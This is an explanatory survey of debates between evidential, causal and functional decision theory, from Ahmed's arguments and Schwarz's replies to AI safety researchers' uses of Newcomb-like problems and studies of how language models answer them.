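Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the light is on. If the evidentialist pays for the box, the predictor probably expected her to, and in that case a lit light means that the box holds the cheque. Paying has a news value of about $2,900, and taking the box free about $2,700. If the light is off, paying has a news value of about −$3,700, and taking the box free about −$3,900. She therefore pays for the box whatever she sees. But before she looks, paying for it is worth −$2,000 and taking it free is worth $1,000. Since she knows what she would do after looking, she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. The causalist looks, takes the box free,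 and gains $1,000 on average.

The same fair coin determines what is in the box for both the evidentialist and the causalist, so the evidentialist cannot blame her worse result on worse opportunities. She might blame it on her inability to commit in advance to taking the box for free, but Wells answers that the causalist cannot commit in advance either and still makes money.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causalists but end up poorer. He derives four problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case of his own in which causalists end up poorer despite equal opportunities. In Weatherson's summary of the reply to Wells, the two agents are in different positions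 when they decide whether to look, because one knows that she will later follow EDT and the other knows that she will later follow CDT.

Weatherson thinks this defence would also undermine the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, comparing the two boxers' winnings is unfair too.

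Weatherson then gives a case that does not depend on such differences. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon has not seen the coin but has predicted Chooser's strategy, meaning what she would say on heads and on tails. It hears her answer and guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs are as follows.

| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
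|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, an evidentialist says "Down", because the demon will have foreseen it and guessed correctly, which gives her 44. But her answers reveal how the coin landed, so the demon also guesses correctly on heads and she gets only 40, for an average of 42. J. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" on both heads and tails. The demon then learns nothing about the coin from the answers and guesses at random, so someone who follows Gallow's theory averages 220 on heads, 34 on tails, and 127 overall.

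This does not vindicate CDT in general, since followers of Arntzenius's version would say "Down" on tails, as evidentialists do. Weatherson does not think it vindicates Gallow either. If the prize of 400 were below 60, the evidentialist would be richer than Gallow's follower, although both would give the same answers as before. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently use wealth as the test of a theory. On heads, the evidentialist gives the same answer as Gallow's follower, with the same information, and earns 180 less. She could point out that "Down" earns more than "Up" on tails, but to explain her result on heads she has to say that the demon gave her worse prospects, which is the causalist's excuse in Newcomb's problem.

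### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's article *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a coin toss to the Death in Damascus problem. You value survival at $1,000. For $1, a merchant will toss a coin that decides which city you go to. Death can predict whether you will use the coin, but not how it will land.

An evidentialist values each city at about $0, because Death will almost certainly be in whichever one she chooses. She values the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so she buys it. A causalist also values the coin at $499, but as in the original case, she values each city by her credence that Death is in the other one. The values of the two cities add up to $1,000, so one of them is always at least $500, and she never buys the coin. Yet half of those who buy it survive, and almost nobody else does.

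Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT but accepts this derivation. On James Joyce's deliberational view, the causalist revises her credences until the two cities tie at $500, $1 more than the coin. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain that Joyce then permits her to pick either city, or to let a mental coin decide. This saves her only if Death cannot predict how she will break the tie.

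Joyce returned to stable and unstable deliberation in a chapter of *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection of essays that Ahmed edited. According to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the chapter lists five conditions for a valid Newcomb problem. For example, the predictor must examine the agent's brain state, and the agent must remain free to reconsider afterwards. Such conditions can rule out badly described cases, but it is less clear that they rule out a Death who can foresee how people break ties.

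Lu doubts that Death could do this, because records of your past behaviour would not cover anything like a meeting with Death, and a simulation of your reasoning would only reach the same tie. But a simulation of your whole brain would also copy whatever breaks the tie. In Lu's other argument, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and you can use a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches you as you kick, you should use the gadget. If he decides where to dive when you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget gets you only the scar. But if he still saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed, players who use the gadget score half the time and the others score 1% of the time. Anyone persuaded by the gadget users' higher scoring rate in the first version will probably be persuaded by it in the second.

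Schwarz's reply, a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, distinguishes four versions of the case. With Ahmed's stakes, the average results seem to be as follows.

| What Death can foresee | Causalist | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how you break a tie | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only how you break a tie | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

EDT does better only in the third version. But the first two are less favourable to CDT than they look, because an evidentialist who counted staying undecided as an option would also value it at $500.

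In the third version, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided. An undecided agent expects to die, so going straight to either city looks better. But if she is sure she will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks $1 better than using it. No choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation here, or might need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. One such rule would favour the coin. A causalist can therefore get Ahmed's answer, but only by adding such a rule to CDT.

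### Losing money voluntarily

In his book, Ahmed also used sequences of choices to argue against CDT. In Newcomb-Insurance, the agent faces a Newcomb problem and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Following CDT nets her $25, but another plan would have netted her $75. Neal objects that no realistic predictor could create this case.

In Psycho-Insurance, pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor expected you to press it and pays $1 if not. You can then bet that the prediction was accurate, which pays $0.50 if you are right and costs $1.50 if you are wrong. If you press and bet, you lose $0.50 whatever the prediction was, but you lose nothing if you do neither. Ahmed argues that a causalist who thinks the predictor probably expected her to press will press and then bet. He calls this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered over time that followers of a theory will each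 time accept, even though the bets together guarantee a loss.

Schwarz answers in *A dutch book against CDT?* that the agent should not stop deliberating there. Pressing and betting is stable and worth −$0.50, but not pressing and then betting is also stable and is worth $0.50. If CDT requires her to choose the best stable option, she avoids the loss. Versions of CDT that permit any stable option are more vulnerable to the loss, though Schwarz is not certain that even they allow her to press.

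*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) bases its argument on a single choice. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the customer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

If a buyer chooses a box, it holds $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average and she loses an average of $0.25 by paying $1 for it. An evidentialist therefore declines. A causalist reasons that at least one box must be full, since the seller cannot have expected her to buy both. Her probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. She values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it.

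The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 instead of $3 in each box she fills, the causalist still values at least one box at $1.01 or more, although buyers get back only about $0.99 on average.

The opportunity reply is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because the causalist could also have declined and lost nothing, so she cannot blame the offer for her loss. She can still say that evidentialists had the better offer and wasted it, since a seller who expects a buyer to decline fills both boxes.

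The second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causalist cannot commit herself to declining on Tuesday, and she treats her later purchase as an event to predict. She expects to lose $0.25 on that purchase, so she pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

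Evidentialists also change their minds over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would pay beforehand to commit herself to one-boxing, but would two-box once she saw the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that seeing the money gives her new evidence, whereas nothing relevant happens to the causalist between Monday and Tuesday.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a causalist should buy a box based on the credences she had before deliberating. Once she settles on one box, the other looks better, so she should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, the box she finally takes is full half the time, so she makes $0.50 on average, more than the evidentialist, and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable. In that case, Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than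 buying, but would understand someone who said that no choice is required or forbidden.

This is a good answer when the causalist is unpredictable, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic computer program is predictable to anyone who knows its code. They also describe a seller who watches for randomising and empties both boxes when she sees it.

Caution might also lead a causalist to decline. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, makes this reply to a related case, using a rule that gives less weight to the chance of better outcomes. If the rule squares probabilities, a box with an even chance of holding $3 is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so the causalist declines. In the Adversarial Offer, however, once she expects to decline, she should think both boxes are probably full, and buying one looks attractive again.

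Schwarz finds one of Gallow's cases harder to answer. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A comes after C). A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the next, and −$100 in the one after that. If you expect to keep your box, the next one seems to hold $100 more. If you expect to swap it, your box seems to hold −$100 and the next one $0. Either way, swapping looks $40 better after the fee. The causalist swaps and probably loses $60, while the evidentialist keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor again gives causalists worse boxes, but admits that paying to swap seems odd when the three boxes were initially equally good choices.

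### Opinion by 2021

Most philosophers who took a side still preferred two boxes when Ahmed's introduction to EDT appeared in September 2021, eight months after Oesterheld and Conitzer's article. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21% towards one-boxing. In 2020, the figures were about 39% and 31%. Nearly half had given some other answer in 2009, and both shares rose because fewer did so in 2020. Among those who chose a side, the share of one-boxers rose from about 40% to 44%.

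These figures are a poor measure of Ahmed's influence. The two surveys sampled different groups, and most respondents did not specialise in decision theory. The question was also about Newcomb's problem rather than EDT, and some one-boxers reject EDT.

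## How AI safety researchers used and disputed the evidential case

Some of the one-boxers who reject EDT work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Newcomb's problem is more realistic for a computer program than for a person, because people can run copies of a program in several places or read its code to predict what it will do.

These researchers came to one-boxing independently of Ahmed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up timeless decision theory in 2010. Both theories recommend one-boxing. Soares, who worked at MIRI, and Levinstein describe their functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Soares and Levinstein did take an argument against CDT from Ahmed,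 which involves a coin that Death cannot predict.

Ahmed also had direct contact with this community. In October 2019, the fund run by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity concerned with suffering on a vast scale, gave him £66,000 to take a year off teaching, research EDT and write another book on it. The grant record, *CLR Fund*, also mentions his conference on self-prediction in decision theory and AI, to which technical AI safety researchers contributed. The fund's managers hoped that his work might eventually help advanced AI systems cooperate, but were unsure whether it would ever apply to AI safety. The grant shows that they valued his research, but it is weaker evidence that his 2014 book had changed anyone's mind.

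### Functional decision theory

Under FDT, you should choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or accurately modelled. The value of an act *a* is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a & s)

Here *s* ranges over states of the world, P is the agent's credences, and G is a diagram of what she thinks depends on what. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one variable by hand and letting the change spread only to whatever depends on it. A causalist can use the same formula with do(Act = a), which sets the act itself. In Newcomb's problem, setting the act doesn't change the prediction, but setting the output of the procedure changes both the act and the prediction, because the predictor made her forecast by working out what that procedure would do. Someone who follows FDT therefore one-boxes.

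Soares and Levinstein add a case, Death on Olympus, in which the best choice is causally dominated. Death has perfectly predicted where you will go. You can also climb Mount Olympus, which has a drawback, but if you die there you can talk with the gods.

| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
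| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, going to either city is better than climbing Olympus, so a causalist goes to a city, dies and gets nothing. Evidentialists and followers of FDT climb and get $500. The extra rule for unstable choices that might rescue CDT in Ahmed's coin case does not help here, because no causalist can choose a dominated act. But the case may not persuade committed two-boxers, who already accept that dominated acts can have better average results.

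### XOR Blackmail and the transparent boxes

Soares and Levinstein reject EDT because of a different case, XOR Blackmail. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you will not. You receive the letter.

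If the predictor is perfect, paying means that the house has no termites, so its news value is −$1,000. Refusing means that the house has termites, so its news value is −$1,000,000. An evidentialist therefore pays. The tickle defence does not help her, because she can know all her own desires and still get this news from her choice.

Someone who follows FDT refuses to pay, because her decision procedure's output affects when letters arrive but not whether she has termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them. People who would pay lose an average of $10,990, made up of $10,000 from termites and $990 from paying $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house has no termites and the letter comes. People who would refuse lose only the $10,000.

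An evidentialist can accept all of this. Before any letter came, she too would have wanted to commit to refusing, because at that point her policy is no evidence about termites. She pays only because she evaluates the act after reading the letter. XOR Blackmail is therefore an argument for updateless reasoning, which means choosing the policy that looked best before you received your present evidence and keeping to it. One could reason this way using ordinary conditional probabilities, without FDT's special dependence on procedures.

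Ahmed would take both boxes in the version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent and the agent can see the $1 million. Because she sees it, she is certain it is there whichever act she chooses, so she expects $1,000 more if she takes both. This commits Ahmed to rejecting updateless reasoning, under which she should leave the $1,000 because the people who find $1 million are those whose policy is to leave the $1,000.

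The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, sides with Ahmed against CDT but finds XOR Blackmail "pretty solidly damning" for EDT. He is drawn to policies one would have wanted to commit to. His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who will die in the desert unless a selfish driver predicts she will pay him $10,000 once she is safe in the city. By then paying gains her nothing, so neither causalists nor evidentialists would pay, and the driver, predicting this, leaves them behind. Carlsmith would pay, and he thinks much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call paying "rational", since everyone agrees it is better to be someone who pays.

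His more serious worry is how much evidence the agent should set aside. She could judge her policy from just before the letter, from her childhood, or from a state in which she does not yet know basic facts of logic, and these standpoints may favour different policies. Ahmed's version of EDT avoids this problem by using whatever evidence the agent has now.

### Objections to FDT

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, argued against ignoring present evidence in a 2019 critique of FDT. In his example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note telling you that she expected you to take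 the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box even though you can see the bomb in it.

Defenders of FDT reply that people with this policy almost never see a bomb, and save $100 whenever they do not. Judged in advance, the policy is good unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you are no longer judging in advance. He holds that when you know exactly what each option will give you, you should take the best one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Carlsmith answers that this principle also counts against ordinary one-boxing. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise you to take both, and one-boxers already choose not to follow that advice.

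Schwarz raised a related objection in 2018. Suppose that having a child would make you miserable, and that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you would probably not exist, so under FDT you should have the child. A defender of FDT can accept this, as she accepts paying the driver in the desert, but the benefit she is supposed to secure by having the child is her own birth.

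MacAskill also asked what counts as modelling a procedure. In his example, a predictor relies on your nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She does not model your reasoning, so FDT recommends two-boxing however accurate she is. If she gradually takes more of your reasoning into account, FDT's advice must switch to one-boxing at some point. Soares and Levinstein hold that a decent approximation of your procedure should still change when your procedure does, which might make the switch less abrupt. But they concede that nobody has a full theory of when two procedures are similar enough.

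They make the same concession about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if something mathematically impossible were true. If your procedure in fact outputs two-boxing on a given input, it could not have output one-boxing on that input, just as seven could not have been even. FDT nevertheless requires you to say what else would be different if it had. Soares and Levinstein reply that the answer is clear in the cases they discuss, because copies of a procedure always give the same output. It is less clear in Egan's Psychopath Button. They draw the diagram so that the agent's procedure determines whether she is a psychopath, and FDT then tells her not to press. They acknowledge that one could instead draw psychopathy as a prior condition that influences her choice. Without a theory of logical counterfactuals, FDT's advice can depend on which diagram is used.

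Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that the published version of Soares and Levinstein's article (2020) never defines good performance, though it declares that EDT gets some cases right that CDT gets wrong. Sjölander measures a theory by how well a whole population would do if someone made everyone in it follow that theory. Under certain assumptions, a new theory does best by this measure. It tells each agent to maximise her own estimate of her counterfactual utility.

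Neal argues that causalists can justify one-boxing without a new theory. He says a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and you could not then tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real chooser's box, so even a causalist should take one box. Carlsmith had already objected to this kind of argument. A simulated chooser who cares only about herself gains nothing from a million that goes to someone else, so a selfish causalist still takes both boxes.

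### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill was also the lead author of *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021), which argues that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. The argument favours FDT as well. MacAskill devised the central argument, which three of the co-authors had each found independently. The working-paper version cites none of Ahmed's own writings, though it does cite another author's chapter in the collection he edited.

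Moral Newcomb replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if the predictor expected you to take only B, and none otherwise.

| | Ten doses in B | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both | 11 lives | 1 life |

Suppose that the universe contains many people who reason as you do and face similar choices. If you take one box, that is evidence that they do too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. These correlated agents multiply the stakes under EDT but add nothing to them under CDT, because you cannot influence them.

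Suppose the predictor is perfect and *n* agents, including you, all choose alike. According to EDT, one-boxing saves 9*n* more lives than two-boxing. According to CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing, whatever *n* is. If your credence in EDT is 1% and you weight each theory's stakes by your credence in it, one-boxing has the higher weighted value when 0.01 × 9*n* exceeds 0.99. The two options are equal with 11 agents, and one-boxing is ahead by 1.08 to 0.99 with 12. A much weaker correlation can also be enough. With a 99% reliable predictor, MacAskill and colleagues calculate that about 1,025 other agents are enough even if your one-boxing makes each of them only one percentage point more likely to one-box.

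The calculation assumes that you should hedge between decision theories rather than follow whichever is correct. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. Taking the empty box along with the opaque one gains you nothing according to CDT and probably loses you a million according to EDT, so even someone with 90% credence in CDT should leave it. This is persuasive, but hedging leads to a regress, because you need another theory to weigh the first two and may be uncertain about that one as well. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

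Hedging between EDT and CDT also requires a common scale. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that the two theories disagree about probabilities and not about how good outcomes are, so the stakes under each can be measured in lives saved. Hedging on this scale does not always favour EDT. Suppose you face a Newcomb problem with $10,000 for charity in one box and a possible $20,000 in the other. Your evil twin faces the same problem at half the stakes and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your good work. With a 99% reliable predictor, the stakes are $10,000 according to CDT but only $4,800 according to EDT.

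Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what you do. If they outnumbered those who choose as you do, EDT would recommend two-boxing, and the wager would support two-boxing too. The authors think you would need a special reason to believe there are more of these agents, since people who resemble you are more likely to act like you than unlike you.

An infinite universe would guarantee enough correlated agents for the wager, but it makes totals hard to compare, because infinitely many people are saved whichever way you choose. "The Evidentialist's Wager" suggests comparing expected value within ever larger regions around you. One-boxing is ahead in every sufficiently large region if most agents there choose as you do. But the ranking can then depend on where people are, even when each person fares equally well under either option, which conflicts with a very plausible principle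 of ethics.

In that infinite setting, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to work. Many people distrust arguments that let a tiny probability of enormous stakes decide what to do, and they have the same reason to distrust this one. The wager also gives no special support to EDT over its rivals. "The Evidentialist's Wager" says that the argument works equally well for FDT, because FDT is also sensitive to correlations between agents who do not influence one another.

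### Cooperation between correlated agents

The wager concerns people who share your altruism. In a 2017 paper on cooperation across the multiverse, Caspar Oesterheld, a co-author of the wager paper, had considered distant agents who reason as you do but want different things. Suppose you can produce either one unit of what you value or three units of what they value, and they face the same choice in reverse. If everyone serves their own values, each side gets one unit from each of its own agents. Under EDT, your helping them is evidence that they are helping you, so each side can instead expect three units from each agent on the other side. If the two sides are equally numerous, both get three times as much as they would by serving their own values.

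Ahmed applied similar reasoning to Alice and Bob in the Prisoners' Dilemma, but Oesterheld built on "superrationality", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had described in the 1980s. Oesterheld proposed that agents here and in unknown civilisations should all promote one compromise among their values. This requires some idea of what those civilisations want, and it appeals only to people who care what happens in places they can never reach.

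How far such agents' choices correlate is uncertain. In Carlsmith's central case, which is the easiest, two perfect copies of a deterministic AI system receive identical inputs and face the same payoffs as Alice and Bob. If a causalist copy is 99% sure that the other will take the $1,000, she values taking it herself at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000. Carlsmith objects that she should expect $1 million from cooperating, not $10,000, because her copy must then cooperate too. He points to Ahmed's Betting on the Past as a simpler case of the same kind. He grants that the argument weakens as the copies differ more in psychology or in what they see, and Oesterheld's distant civilisations differ from us in both.

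AI systems are a more promising application, because many agents already run on the same few models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) define the similarity *b* between two players as the probability that one would switch strategy along with the other. Mutual cooperation is stable when neither player would gain by switching, given that the other may switch too. For Alice and Bob, this takes a *b* of only 0.001, which is also where an evidentialist starts to cooperate. The framework reduces to standard game theory for independent players when *b* is 0 and to the theory of exact copies when *b* is 1.

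They developed this account to capture behaviour they had already seen in experiments. They had told nine language models, on a scale from 0% to 100%, how similar each was to the other player in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a causalist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and never cooperated above 80% similarity.

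The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs rather than the common good, as one would expect from evidential reasoning. But other results suggest a cruder process, since three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. With more than two players, cooperation became much harder to achieve.

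It is also unclear whether training by trial and error produces agents that reason this way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, cite a 2021 result that standard learning agents in Newcomb-like environments can settle only on ratifiable policies, those that still look best once the agent expects to follow them. Such agents may therefore never learn to one-box. Their own agent, which picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome, does learn to one-box.

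### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on a set of Newcomb-like questions and found that more capable models were more likely to favour one-boxing. The set has become a benchmark called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the benchmark has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory implies, and 130 about which choice the model itself favours. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7.

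This does not mean that the models have adopted EDT, because most of DTBench's questions about attitudes do not distinguish EDT from FDT. A post from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, reports that the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the Smoking Lesion. FDT recommends that combination, and so does EDT if the tickle defence works. When asked directly which theory they prefer, models tend to name FDT. According to another 2026 post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 trials. These models have probably read much of what FDT's supporters have written online, so their agreement is poor evidence that the theory is right.

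Their stated views are also easy to change. The same post reports that another model, Kimi K2.6, was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory after being trained on dilemmas involving a twin.

Some of the test questions also measure things other than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a user when it notices that her program will train an AI agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The test counts that as the causalist answer, but a model might give it because it thinks an assistant has no duty to raise the matter.
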